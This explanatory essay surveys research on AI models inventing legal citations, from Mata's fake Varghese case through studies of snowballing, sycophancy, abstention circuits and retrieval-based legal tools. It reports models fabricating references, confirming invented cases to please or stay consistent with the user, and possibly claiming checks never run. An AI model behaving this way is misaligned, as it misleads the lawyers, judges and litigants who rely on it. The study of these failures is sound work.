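Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, studied invented books and articles in computer science. They picked 200 topics at random from a standard list and asked each of six models for five existing references on each topic, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title invented if a Bing search for the exact title returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the older GPT-3 73.6%.

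The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without giving it any outside source. They did this in two ways:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference existed. The researchers collected ten answers to each and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. Because chatbots can lean towards one answer depending on the phrasing, they tried three versions. One simply asked, and the other two mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the title.
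- **Indirect questions** asked who the authors were. The researchers asked three times, in separate sessions, and had the model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped. The average overlap was the score.

The second method borrows from police interviewing. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because two people making up a story may both answer "yes" to the same question but will probably disagree on the details. Similarly, a model asked several times who wrote a paper should name the same authors each time if a real paper appeared often in its training data, but will tend to give different names if it is inventing them.

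The researchers compared the methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

For GPT-4, the plainest direct question and the author question scored almost the same, at 0.887 and 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the author question did better than any direct one. GPT-4 came out two weeks after the March filing, so Schwartz must have done his original research with an earlier model, the kind for which asking "is it real?" was the weaker test. He also asked only once, in the old conversation, whereas Agrawal and colleagues asked ten times.

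Both methods made mistakes. Direct questions often failed to expose invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic that has no survey. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Sometimes a model could not say who wrote a genuine paper, so the paper looked fake. Neither method worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model or GPT-3. The researchers called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and noted that a publication index would be more accurate.

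They concluded from the scores that the models had enough information to recognise many of their inventions, and that part of the fault lay in how the models generate text. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the information appeared when an outsider compared several answers, and a model writing a single reply has no other answers to compare. Better training might still teach a model to express doubt about its inventions in a single reply.

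#### The indirect test applied to *Varghese*

The test can be applied to court decisions with little change. Suppose Schwartz had asked ChatGPT in three new conversations which judge wrote the opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and the answers were Jordan, Rosenbaum and Jordan. The first and third answers match, so that pair scores 100%. The other two pairs score zero, making the average overlap 33%. The same question about *Brown v. Board of Education* should produce Earl Warren every time and score 100%. If Schwartz had instead asked ten times whether *Varghese* was real and ChatGPT had said yes eight times, the direct score would have been 80%, which an obscure real case might also get.

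The choice of question matters. Asking who the defendant was would be useless, because the case name contains the answer. Asking what the dispute was about is nearly as bad, since a surname and an airline suggest a passenger's claim, and the model could guess that three times in a row. The same problem arose with Hillier and Lieberman. A low score would not prove that a case was invented either, because the model may never have learned who wrote a real but little-cited decision from 1984. At most, the test could have given Schwartz a reason to look for the cases in a law library.

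ChatGPT gave two conflicting versions of *Petersen*, which amounts to an accidental test of this kind. Anyone who compared the March and April filings could have seen the contradiction without searching a database.

### How one error leads to the next

The other study from May 2023, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, examines what happens after a model has committed to an answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions and put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. One set asked whether a number was prime, and all the numbers were. Another asked whether a given state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the last set listed twelve flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

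These questions take several steps to work out, but the models nearly always answered first and explained afterwards. The first token was "yes" or "no" 98.4% of the time for ChatGPT and 95.7% for GPT-4. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only about 17%. After a wrong answer, both always went on to justify it. GPT-4 stated, for example, that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.)

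Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim separately, in a new session. GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a false statement to stay consistent with an earlier one, although it can identify the statement as false when asked about it separately.

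The percentages probably overstate how well the models could check themselves. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, and the right response to a follow-up about a false claim was generally "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. But that tendency doesn't explain all the examples. GPT-4 first claimed that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but gave the correct college, Bowdoin, when asked separately.

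Zhang and colleagues also told the models to think step by step before answering. The errors about senators disappeared, and the error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when a model did make a mistake, it usually continued to build on it. Later models routinely work through a problem before they answer, so the original error rates no longer describe current systems.

Snowballing fits the second answer in Schwartz's screenshots especially well. ChatGPT had just written that *Varghese* was real, so when he asked for its source, a consistent reply had to name one, and a real case would be in Westlaw and LexisNexis. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the conversation strengthens the model's association with the invented answer. Each mention of *Varghese* would then have made the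 next confirmation more likely.

The comparison is limited because GPT-4 had learned enough arithmetic to reject 13 as a factor, whereas ChatGPT had no stored fact about *Varghese* to check its own text against. Snowballing can explain why ChatGPT kept confirming that the case was real, but not why it invented the case. A new conversation would have removed the influence of earlier answers, but the model would still have had nothing to check the case against.

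### Agreement with the user

ChatGPT may also have confirmed that *Varghese* was real because Schwartz appeared to want it to be. He had spent the conversation asking for cases that supported his client. People who score responses during post-training tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

In his last question, Schwartz reversed the wording and asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT answered no. A tendency to say yes to everything doesn't explain this answer. The answer fits a model that stays consistent with its earlier text, but it also fits one that infers what the user hopes is true and agrees with that, however the question is phrased.

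To separate the two explanations, Schwartz would have had to challenge the case openly, for instance by writing that the judge could find no such case and that he believed it was fake. A model that mainly agrees with its user should then have given up *Varghese*, while one that mainly stays consistent should have kept defending it. By his June account, Schwartz did suspect the case, but he never told ChatGPT. His use of the word "fake" hinted at suspicion, and ChatGPT still said the cases were real. That is slight evidence for consistency, but three questions in one conversation can't support a much stronger conclusion.

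Neither cause is necessary. Agrawal and colleagues questioned models directly, with no long conversation beforehand and no client to defend, and the models still confirmed some invented titles because they sounded plausible. ChatGPT might have confirmed *Varghese* for the same reason, since the case had a well-formed citation, a real airline and a real court.

The original requests also presupposed that cases existed. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond to this kind of false premise by having them complete lists with openings such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", an imaginary artist. The Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes, never declined. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers. The larger ones invented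 over 30%.

Ivgi and colleagues also compared models before and after training to follow instructions, using questions that did have answers. The trained versions generally repeated themselves less and invented more. The largest Llama 3 model was an exception and often stopped early or changed the subject. A prompt that demands 25 items leaves little room to decline, and these are old models, so the rates can't be applied to chatbots in 2026. But "give me some cases" is the same kind of demand, and ChatGPT also responded by inventing items.

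### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look inside it for signs that it lacks an answer, which is more direct than asking it questions. Some of this work has traced inventions to circuits that recognise names, a circuit being a small group of a network's parts that together produce one behaviour. In an account published by Anthropic's researchers in 2025, the model declines by default when it lacks information, but a familiar name switches that default off, so the model may answer even when the fact is missing. The real airline and court in *Varghese* might have had this effect on ChatGPT, but this is a guess, since nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model.

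*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examined more generally how models choose between answering and abstaining. The researchers tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some asked about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which they had removed. Each set also included questions that the model could answer.

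They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, or logit, for every token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an admission such as "I don't know":

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. In one example, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because logits are logarithmic, the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. Across the study, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

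The average AUROC was 0.811, meaning that a randomly chosen answerable question would have a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The margin therefore distinguished the two kinds of question, though imperfectly, before the models wrote anything. Yet 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A model can rank questions fairly well and still answer too many of them, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, while the decision to answer depends on where the threshold between answering and abstaining is set.

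Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that produced the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each part, trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and noted which gates stayed open or closed under pressure to do the opposite. Typically about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that pushed the network towards answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards abstaining tended to be in later layers, and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had built up by then.

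When the researchers amplified the parts that favoured abstaining, by up to three times, unsupported answers fell from about 30% to 20%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32% to 41.5%. Even amplifying those parts a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. However, removing the parts that favoured answering also made the models answer more of the questions they had previously declined, apparently because those parts also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

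A small program trained to read these parts raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points over the model itself, and cut wrongful refusals from 32% to about 13%. The models contained useful information that their answers did not fully reflect, so missing knowledge does not fully explain their confident answers. Nguyen and colleagues call the problem a failure of control rather than knowledge.

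Small models are convenient for such work because researchers can switch their parts on and off thousands of times. Experiments on them can show that a mechanism exists and recurs across several model families, but not that ChatGPT had it in 2023 or that today's largest systems have it in the same form. Within each family the larger models generally had higher AUROC scores, so the errors may become rarer with size. The program also improved decisions in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test the leading commercial systems.

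The study's questions also differ from legal research. They had no supportable answer, much like Schwartz's request for decisions that no court had issued. The study did not cover wrong answers to questions that have a right one, such as a real case cited with the wrong page number. It also did not have any model review a citation it had already written.

All of these experiments tested models without a search tool. When a user asks a model with a search tool "Is Varghese a real case", the software can look up the citation and add "not found" to the conversation before the model replies. The model still has to run the search and give the result more weight than its own earlier answer. If it writes that it has checked without running a search, the user is relying on an unverified answer, as Schwartz was.

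## The first measurements: chatbots and legal research tools, 2024 to 2026

The *Mata* filing proved that a chatbot could invent case law, but not how often that happened or whether a research product with a real legal database would do better. Researchers at Stanford and Yale published the first systematic figures on both questions in 2024. In *Large Legal Fictions*, released that January, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots about real federal cases. Several of them then tested tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers.

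### Questions about federal cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 decisions at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the trial courts. They balanced the sample across years and regions, so most of the cases were obscure. They put more than 800,000 queries to four models of the time (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2), using fourteen kinds of question:

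- Four easy ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its reporter citation is and who wrote the opinion.
- Four of moderate difficulty asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the ruling below, and for a quotation from the opinion, a precedent it cites, and the year in which the Supreme Court overruled it.
- Six hard ones asked whether two decisions agree, and for a case's facts, procedural stage, later history, core legal question and central holding.

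Existing databases supplied the correct answers to nine of these. The other five covered matters ranging from a case's facts to its holding. For these, the researchers took 100 cases per court level and asked each question twice, at a setting that lets the model's answers vary. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so every contradiction reveals an error, but this method misses mistakes that the model repeats. The error rates for these five questions are therefore minimums.

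On the questions with known answers, the models were wrong between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2). Those rates come from prompts that began with three sample questions and answers. Without the samples, the models declined more often and made fewer errors. GPT-4's error rates without samples show how much depended on the question and the court:

| Question to GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
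|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | not asked |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The task behind the zero in the first row was easy, because the prompt included the citation and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series abbreviated "U.S." GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing when asked whether an appeals court affirmed or reversed.

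The citation question comes closest to what happened in *Mata*, but its error rate is misleading on its own because refusals did not count as errors. When the prompt included the three samples, GPT-4's error rate on trial court citations fell from 61% to 27%, while its refusal rate rose from 39% to 73%. Errors and refusals together made up nearly 100% of responses with or without the samples, so GPT-4 almost never gave the right citation, and its error rate fell only because it refused more often. GPT-3.5's error rate rose with the samples. Without them, it was wrong on 70% of trial court citations and declined most of the rest, and with them it was wrong on 94%.

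This is early evidence that how much a model invents depends on more than gaps in its knowledge. However, it concerns the wording of a prompt, not how the models were trained. The question was also partly unfair because it gave only the case name, and many lower-court cases share names such as *United States v. Johnson*.

Errors were rarest for famous cases. The researchers ranked the Supreme Court cases in their sample by how central they are in the network of later citations, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models made the fewest errors on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s, and more on the oldest and newest. Among the appeals courts, they did best on the Ninth and Second Circuits, which include California and New York, and generally worst on those in the middle of the country. These patterns fit the idea that a model retains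 a case when its training text mentions it often. The D.C. Circuit is an exception, because the models did worst on it even though lawyers consider it the most influential appeals court.

### Invented cases and false premises

When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether real appeals court cases existed, it answered yes for 99.7% of them. They also made up cases with plausible names and citations, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". GPT-3.5 answered yes for 80% of the invented appeals court cases and 97% of the invented trial court cases, so a yes was almost no evidence that a case existed. These are the nearest available figures for the question Schwartz asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*, although he used an earlier version and asked in the middle of a conversation.

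GPT-4 accepted fewer than 7% of the invented cases at any level, but it also denied that 17% to 24% of the real ones existed. Llama 2 accepted none of the invented cases, and when given three sample answers, it denied that any of the real ones existed.

The researchers also asked questions with false premises. They asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in cases where that judge had written no dissent, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true for 69% of the questions about Supreme Court dissents and 53% of those about overrulings. GPT-3.5 did so for 34% and 82%, and PaLM 2 for nearly all of them. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because it wrote that the case or the judge did not exist. A lawyer might notice a false premise in their own question, but a self-represented litigant probably would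 not. Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risks were highest for the people who most needed cheap legal help.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Dahl and colleagues could not see the internal probabilities of three of the four models, so they estimated confidence by repeating each question. They took the model's most likely answer, collected ten more answers with some randomness, and counted how many matched it. If eight matched, the confidence was 80%, and a well-calibrated model should be right on about 80% of such questions.

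The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so zero is perfect. It was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 was right more often than GPT-3.5, but its confidence was a worse guide to when it was wrong.

A model can be well calibrated and still be inaccurate. PaLM 2 got essentially every appeals court citation wrong, yet its calibration error on that question was only 0.004, because it gave a different wrong answer almost every time and so its confidence score was close to zero. A user who saw only one answer would have had no sign of this, but asking ten times would have revealed the inconsistency, as with the indirect questions of Agrawal and colleagues. Dahl and colleagues also found that a statistical correction of the confidence scores reduced GPT-4's calibration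 error to 0.033, so the repeated answers contained usable information about when to distrust the model.

Newer models have replaced all four, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of a chatbot's error rate in 2026. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) accept that models have improved enormously since the study, but point to invented material in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. Liu and colleagues found no steady decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

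### How a legal research tool uses retrieval

By the time *Large Legal Fictions* appeared, the main legal publishers were selling a remedy. Their products relied on retrieval, in a form usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A typical query goes through four steps:

1. A lawyer types a question in ordinary language, such as whether an employer in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
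2. The software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches the database for texts with similar numbers. It may also search for keywords.
3. It filters the results, extracts passages and adds them to the model's input together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the tool supplies links to the decisions or statutes behind it.

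*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. The advantage should be greatest for obscure cases, where Dahl and colleagues had found the models weakest.

### Where each step can fail

The search can return a text that resembles the question without answering it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision with a correct citation. The plaintiff was William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in the roughly 900-word ruling, which probably made it look like a match. Hardly any court has cited the decision. Judge Brinkema wrote it, but the tool's answer also mentioned a Judge Ellis as if he had.

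Sometimes a search can't succeed until someone has identified the legal issue. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, which a law student would have been expected to recognize before starting any research.

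A passage can also be relevant but out of date. The Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, and with it the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, but Lexis+ AI still gave that test as the law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and which no court has overturned. A lawyer who followed the link would have reached *Reynolds*, which carried a favourable symbol, so a warning flag on *Casey* would not have helped.

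The model may misread the right passage even when it is in the input. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, produced three clear examples of misgrounded citations. It reported that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a bank which takes back the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Court held the opposite. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, the tool attributed the defendant company's promise to the court. It also wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do.

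Outright invention was rarer. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues traced it to a 1996 court decision among the search results; the tool had presented a judge's view as the wording of a rule.

The links can go wrong too. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. In one answer, the tool stated an exception to a rule without a citation, using wording from a Missouri decision that a higher court had overruled. If they are right, the tool left out citations where readers most needed them.

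Legal research databases may contain fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake *Varghese* opinion in June 2023, because Judge Castel had attached it to his sanctions order, and added links to the decisions it cites. Within days, both companies had replaced the searchable text with an image. By 2026 they were attaching warnings to court decisions that discuss invented citations and leaving those citations unlinked, though they still occasionally linked a fake case name to the real decision at the same volume and page.

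### Testing the research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for its claim.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running any of them except one on abortion law. They did this so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned points on which courts disagreed or the law had changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

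They judged each answer in two stages:

- An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information.
- If it was correct, they checked its sources. It was misgrounded if a key claim cited a source that did not support it or did not apply, and ungrounded if the key claims had no citation.

In the researchers' example, the statement "the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and classed refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

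| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, regulations and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar overall error rates for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, but nearly half of the complete answers it gave were wrong, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false sentence was enough to fail an answer, which put longer answers at a disadvantage.

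The 17% to 33% range is therefore the share of answers with at least one false or unsupported claim, not the share of citations that were invented. It is not directly comparable with the 58% to 88% that Dahl and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different questions and marked the answers by different rules.

The tools should be compared with GPT-4, which answered the same 202 questions without a database. All three made fewer errors than GPT-4. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only the questions a tool answered directly, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. This is a poor result for retrieval, especially because Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. If anything, the test was biased against GPT-4, because the researchers discouraged it from declining to answer by instructing it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

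The researchers also looked for causes by comparing each wrong answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. An error could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the wrong answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, whereas Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. These percentages are approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had found but not which passages reached the model.

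The tools did well on questions with false premises. For example, one question relied on a deadline that Congress had changed, and Lexis+ AI identified the change and cited the new provision. Sycophancy contributed to at most 6% of any tool's errors.

### What the vendors had promised

The companies' main defence concerned the meaning of "hallucination". When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool in 2024, it said "our promise is not perfection" and promised only that every linked citation would be free of hallucination, meaning that the link would lead to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to reserve the word for cases, statutes and regulations that do not exist, though another had used it for any plausible answer that was completely false.

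Magesh and colleagues replied that under the narrow meaning, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as hallucination-free. They thought a misleading link to a real case could be more dangerous than a link to a fake one, because it takes longer to discover. The narrow promise still has some value, since a lawyer who had used such a tool in 2023 would probably not have cited *Varghese*, and the errors the researchers describe mostly involve real documents. But "hallucination-free" suggests that a tool's answers are reliable, and neither company had shown that its answers were.

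Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times, so the only Thomson Reuters product in their first results was the more limited Ask Practical Law AI. The company gave them access after those results came out, and they added the Westlaw figures in June 2024.

A more serious objection is that the questions were harder than the ones lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues concede that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use, and only the vendors know what lawyers normally ask. But they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising implied, and a varied set of difficult questions is enough for that. They also concede that an answer they marked as wrong could still help a lawyer who treats it as a starting point. For example, an overruled case may lead to the decision that overruled it.

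Grading required some judgment, as Mik's point about defensible answers suggests. A fourth reviewer, using only the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

### Evidence up to late 2026

The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the article in 2025, and people kept citing its figures after the tested versions of the products had been replaced. In June 2026 UNC Law Library gave 17% to 33% as the error rate of legal research systems, with *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals decision, as an example. Demir (2026) quoted the same range that October in *Commit or Abstain?*. Neither had a newer measurement to compare it with, although the Lexis+ AI results predate even the tool's second version. The range is good evidence that retrieval did not solve the problem in 2024, but it doesn't show how reliable the current versions are.

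According to Demir, in October 2026 the federal court for eastern New York dealt with filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool and admitted not confirming them. Unlike Schwartz, this filer was using AI inside one of the two leading legal databases and could have read the sources there. A single case can't show how often filers fail to check what these tools produce.

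Demir also tested a situation that retrieval tools face whenever a search fails, in which every candidate looks relevant but none is right. The experiment uses CaseHOLD, a collection of passages in which a court cites a decision and summarises its holding in parentheses. The summary is blanked out, and the model has to choose it from five similar ones. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct summary with one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

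Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini did worst. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that had one. None of the text-generating models rejected a correct holding more than 8% of the time.

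Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all passages, but the rate fell to 9.4% when Demir accepted its choice only if a particular decision model agreed. This also made more work for people, because the share of passages sent for review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Demir's experiment measured how readily the models choose a case and did not test any legal product. Demir gave the models a short passage from the citing court, but not the cited opinion or a search tool, and ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings. Most of the models were small and inexpensive. Still, the experiment isolates a weakness that a database can't fix. If a search returns five plausible cases and none supports the claim, the tool must be able to report that it found no supporting case.

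### Judging a claim by its authority

Many of the AI errors that courts now find are misgrounded citations, which cite a real authority for a proposition it does not support. By October 19, 2026, the scholar Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations in a public database, and Demir notes that 933 of them involved misgrounded citations. These errors came from all kinds of AI, and the true number is probably higher, because a judge has to read the cited case to notice one.

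Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should therefore stop treating the invented case as the standard example of legal error. They propose to judge each claim by whether it has "legal warrant", meaning that the authority offered for it meets five conditions:

- it exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies to the user's court, facts and stage of proceedings;
- it is current on the relevant date;
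- it carries the legal weight that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not pass for binding law.

In the paper's main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, so a citation checker would pass it. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this user. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company, so checking the citation alone cannot show whether the answer is correct.

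The test applies to any claim that might change what a user does, such as one about a deadline, a right or the choice of court. Taranukhin and Shwartz also grade how the system responds when warrant is weak or missing. It may need to narrow its answer, ask for a fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or decline. A system that declines everything makes no false claims, but they still count this as a failure because it withholds information that the law supports.

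Magesh and colleagues had already marked an answer as misgrounded if it relied on an overruled case or on law from the wrong jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz add a separate record for each claim, so an evaluator can see whether a tool tends to cite outdated law, the wrong court's law, or the right law for too broad a proposition. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these problems, which need different fixes.

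Taranukhin and Shwartz offer thin evidence of their own. They wrote six questions and three answers to each by hand, which gave them 42 pairs of claims and authorities to label. They tested no AI system, and they chose the questions so that a real citation would accompany a bad answer. The exercise shows that the labels can separate whether a citation supports a claim from whether it exists, but it doesn't measure how often tools cite real authorities that don't support their claims. The method would also be expensive. People with legal training would have to check the claims, since automated graders tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they grade. Checking only whether a citation exists is a much cruder test, but software can run it on thousands of filings.

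Whether an answer is warranted also depends on facts that the user may not supply. Lou and Shin criticize legal benchmarks for using questions that experts have already tidied up by ordering the relevant facts and removing the irrelevant ones. Self-represented litigants leave things out, bury the important point in a long story, and rely on popular beliefs about the law. When Lou and Shin rewrote a sample of law exam questions to introduce such flaws, all three models they tested performed worse. The questions in *Hallucination-Free?* were similarly tidy. A litigant might ask only, "I lost my case, do I have 30 days to appeal?" without mentioning that the opponent was a federal agency. The right response is to ask who the opponent was.

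## False references in expert declarations, 2024 to 2025

Expert witnesses cite academic articles instead of cases. In late 2024, opposing lawyers began to find that some of those articles did not exist.

An expert declaration is a written statement that a specialist signs under penalty of perjury. It takes the place of in-person testimony, often early in a case. A judge who finds a fake case in a brief can ignore it and apply the real ones, because judges know the law and can look it up. But judges rely on experts for knowledge they lack themselves, so one false reference in a declaration gives the judge reason to doubt everything else the expert says, including the parts with no references.

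An expert who signs a declaration swears that it is true, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers tend to leave the academic literature to the expert they have hired, but *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, a law review article, argues that their professional duty of diligence includes checking expert testimony for hallucinated citations.

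### How a placeholder became a reference

Minnesota bans some uses of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the ban as a violation of free speech, and in October 2024 they asked a federal court to suspend it while the case continued. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded on November 1 with declarations from two academics. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation. Ellison relied on him to argue that answering deepfakes with true speech would not undo their harm.

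Two weeks later, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported that one of Hancock's sources, a 2023 article by "Hwang, J., Zhang, X., & Wang, Y." on deepfakes and political attitudes, did not exist. The journal was real, but the cited pages contained unrelated articles. The DOI, a permanent link that identifies an academic article, led to an error page. The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the other references and could not find a second article, supposedly by De keersmaecker and Roets, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. Like the invented cases in *Mata*, both references combine a real publication and believable numbers with the title of a work that does not exist.

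Hancock explained himself in a new declaration on November 27, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. He thought the errors had probably arisen like this:

1. He outlined his points in Microsoft Word and typed "[cite]" where he meant to add a reference later.
2. He pasted some of the points into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with an instruction such as "draft a short paragraph based on the following points".
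3. GPT-4o wrote the paragraph and put a reference where the placeholder had been.
4. He pasted the paragraph back into Word and edited it. The placeholder was supposed to remind him to add the source, and it was gone.

Hancock had known what he meant to cite. For one of the two paragraphs, it was an article he had co-written in 2021 and already cited two paragraphs earlier. But the prompt, as he remembered it, did not name the article. The model probably treated "[cite]" as a request for a reference, much like "give me some cases" in Schwartz's conversation.

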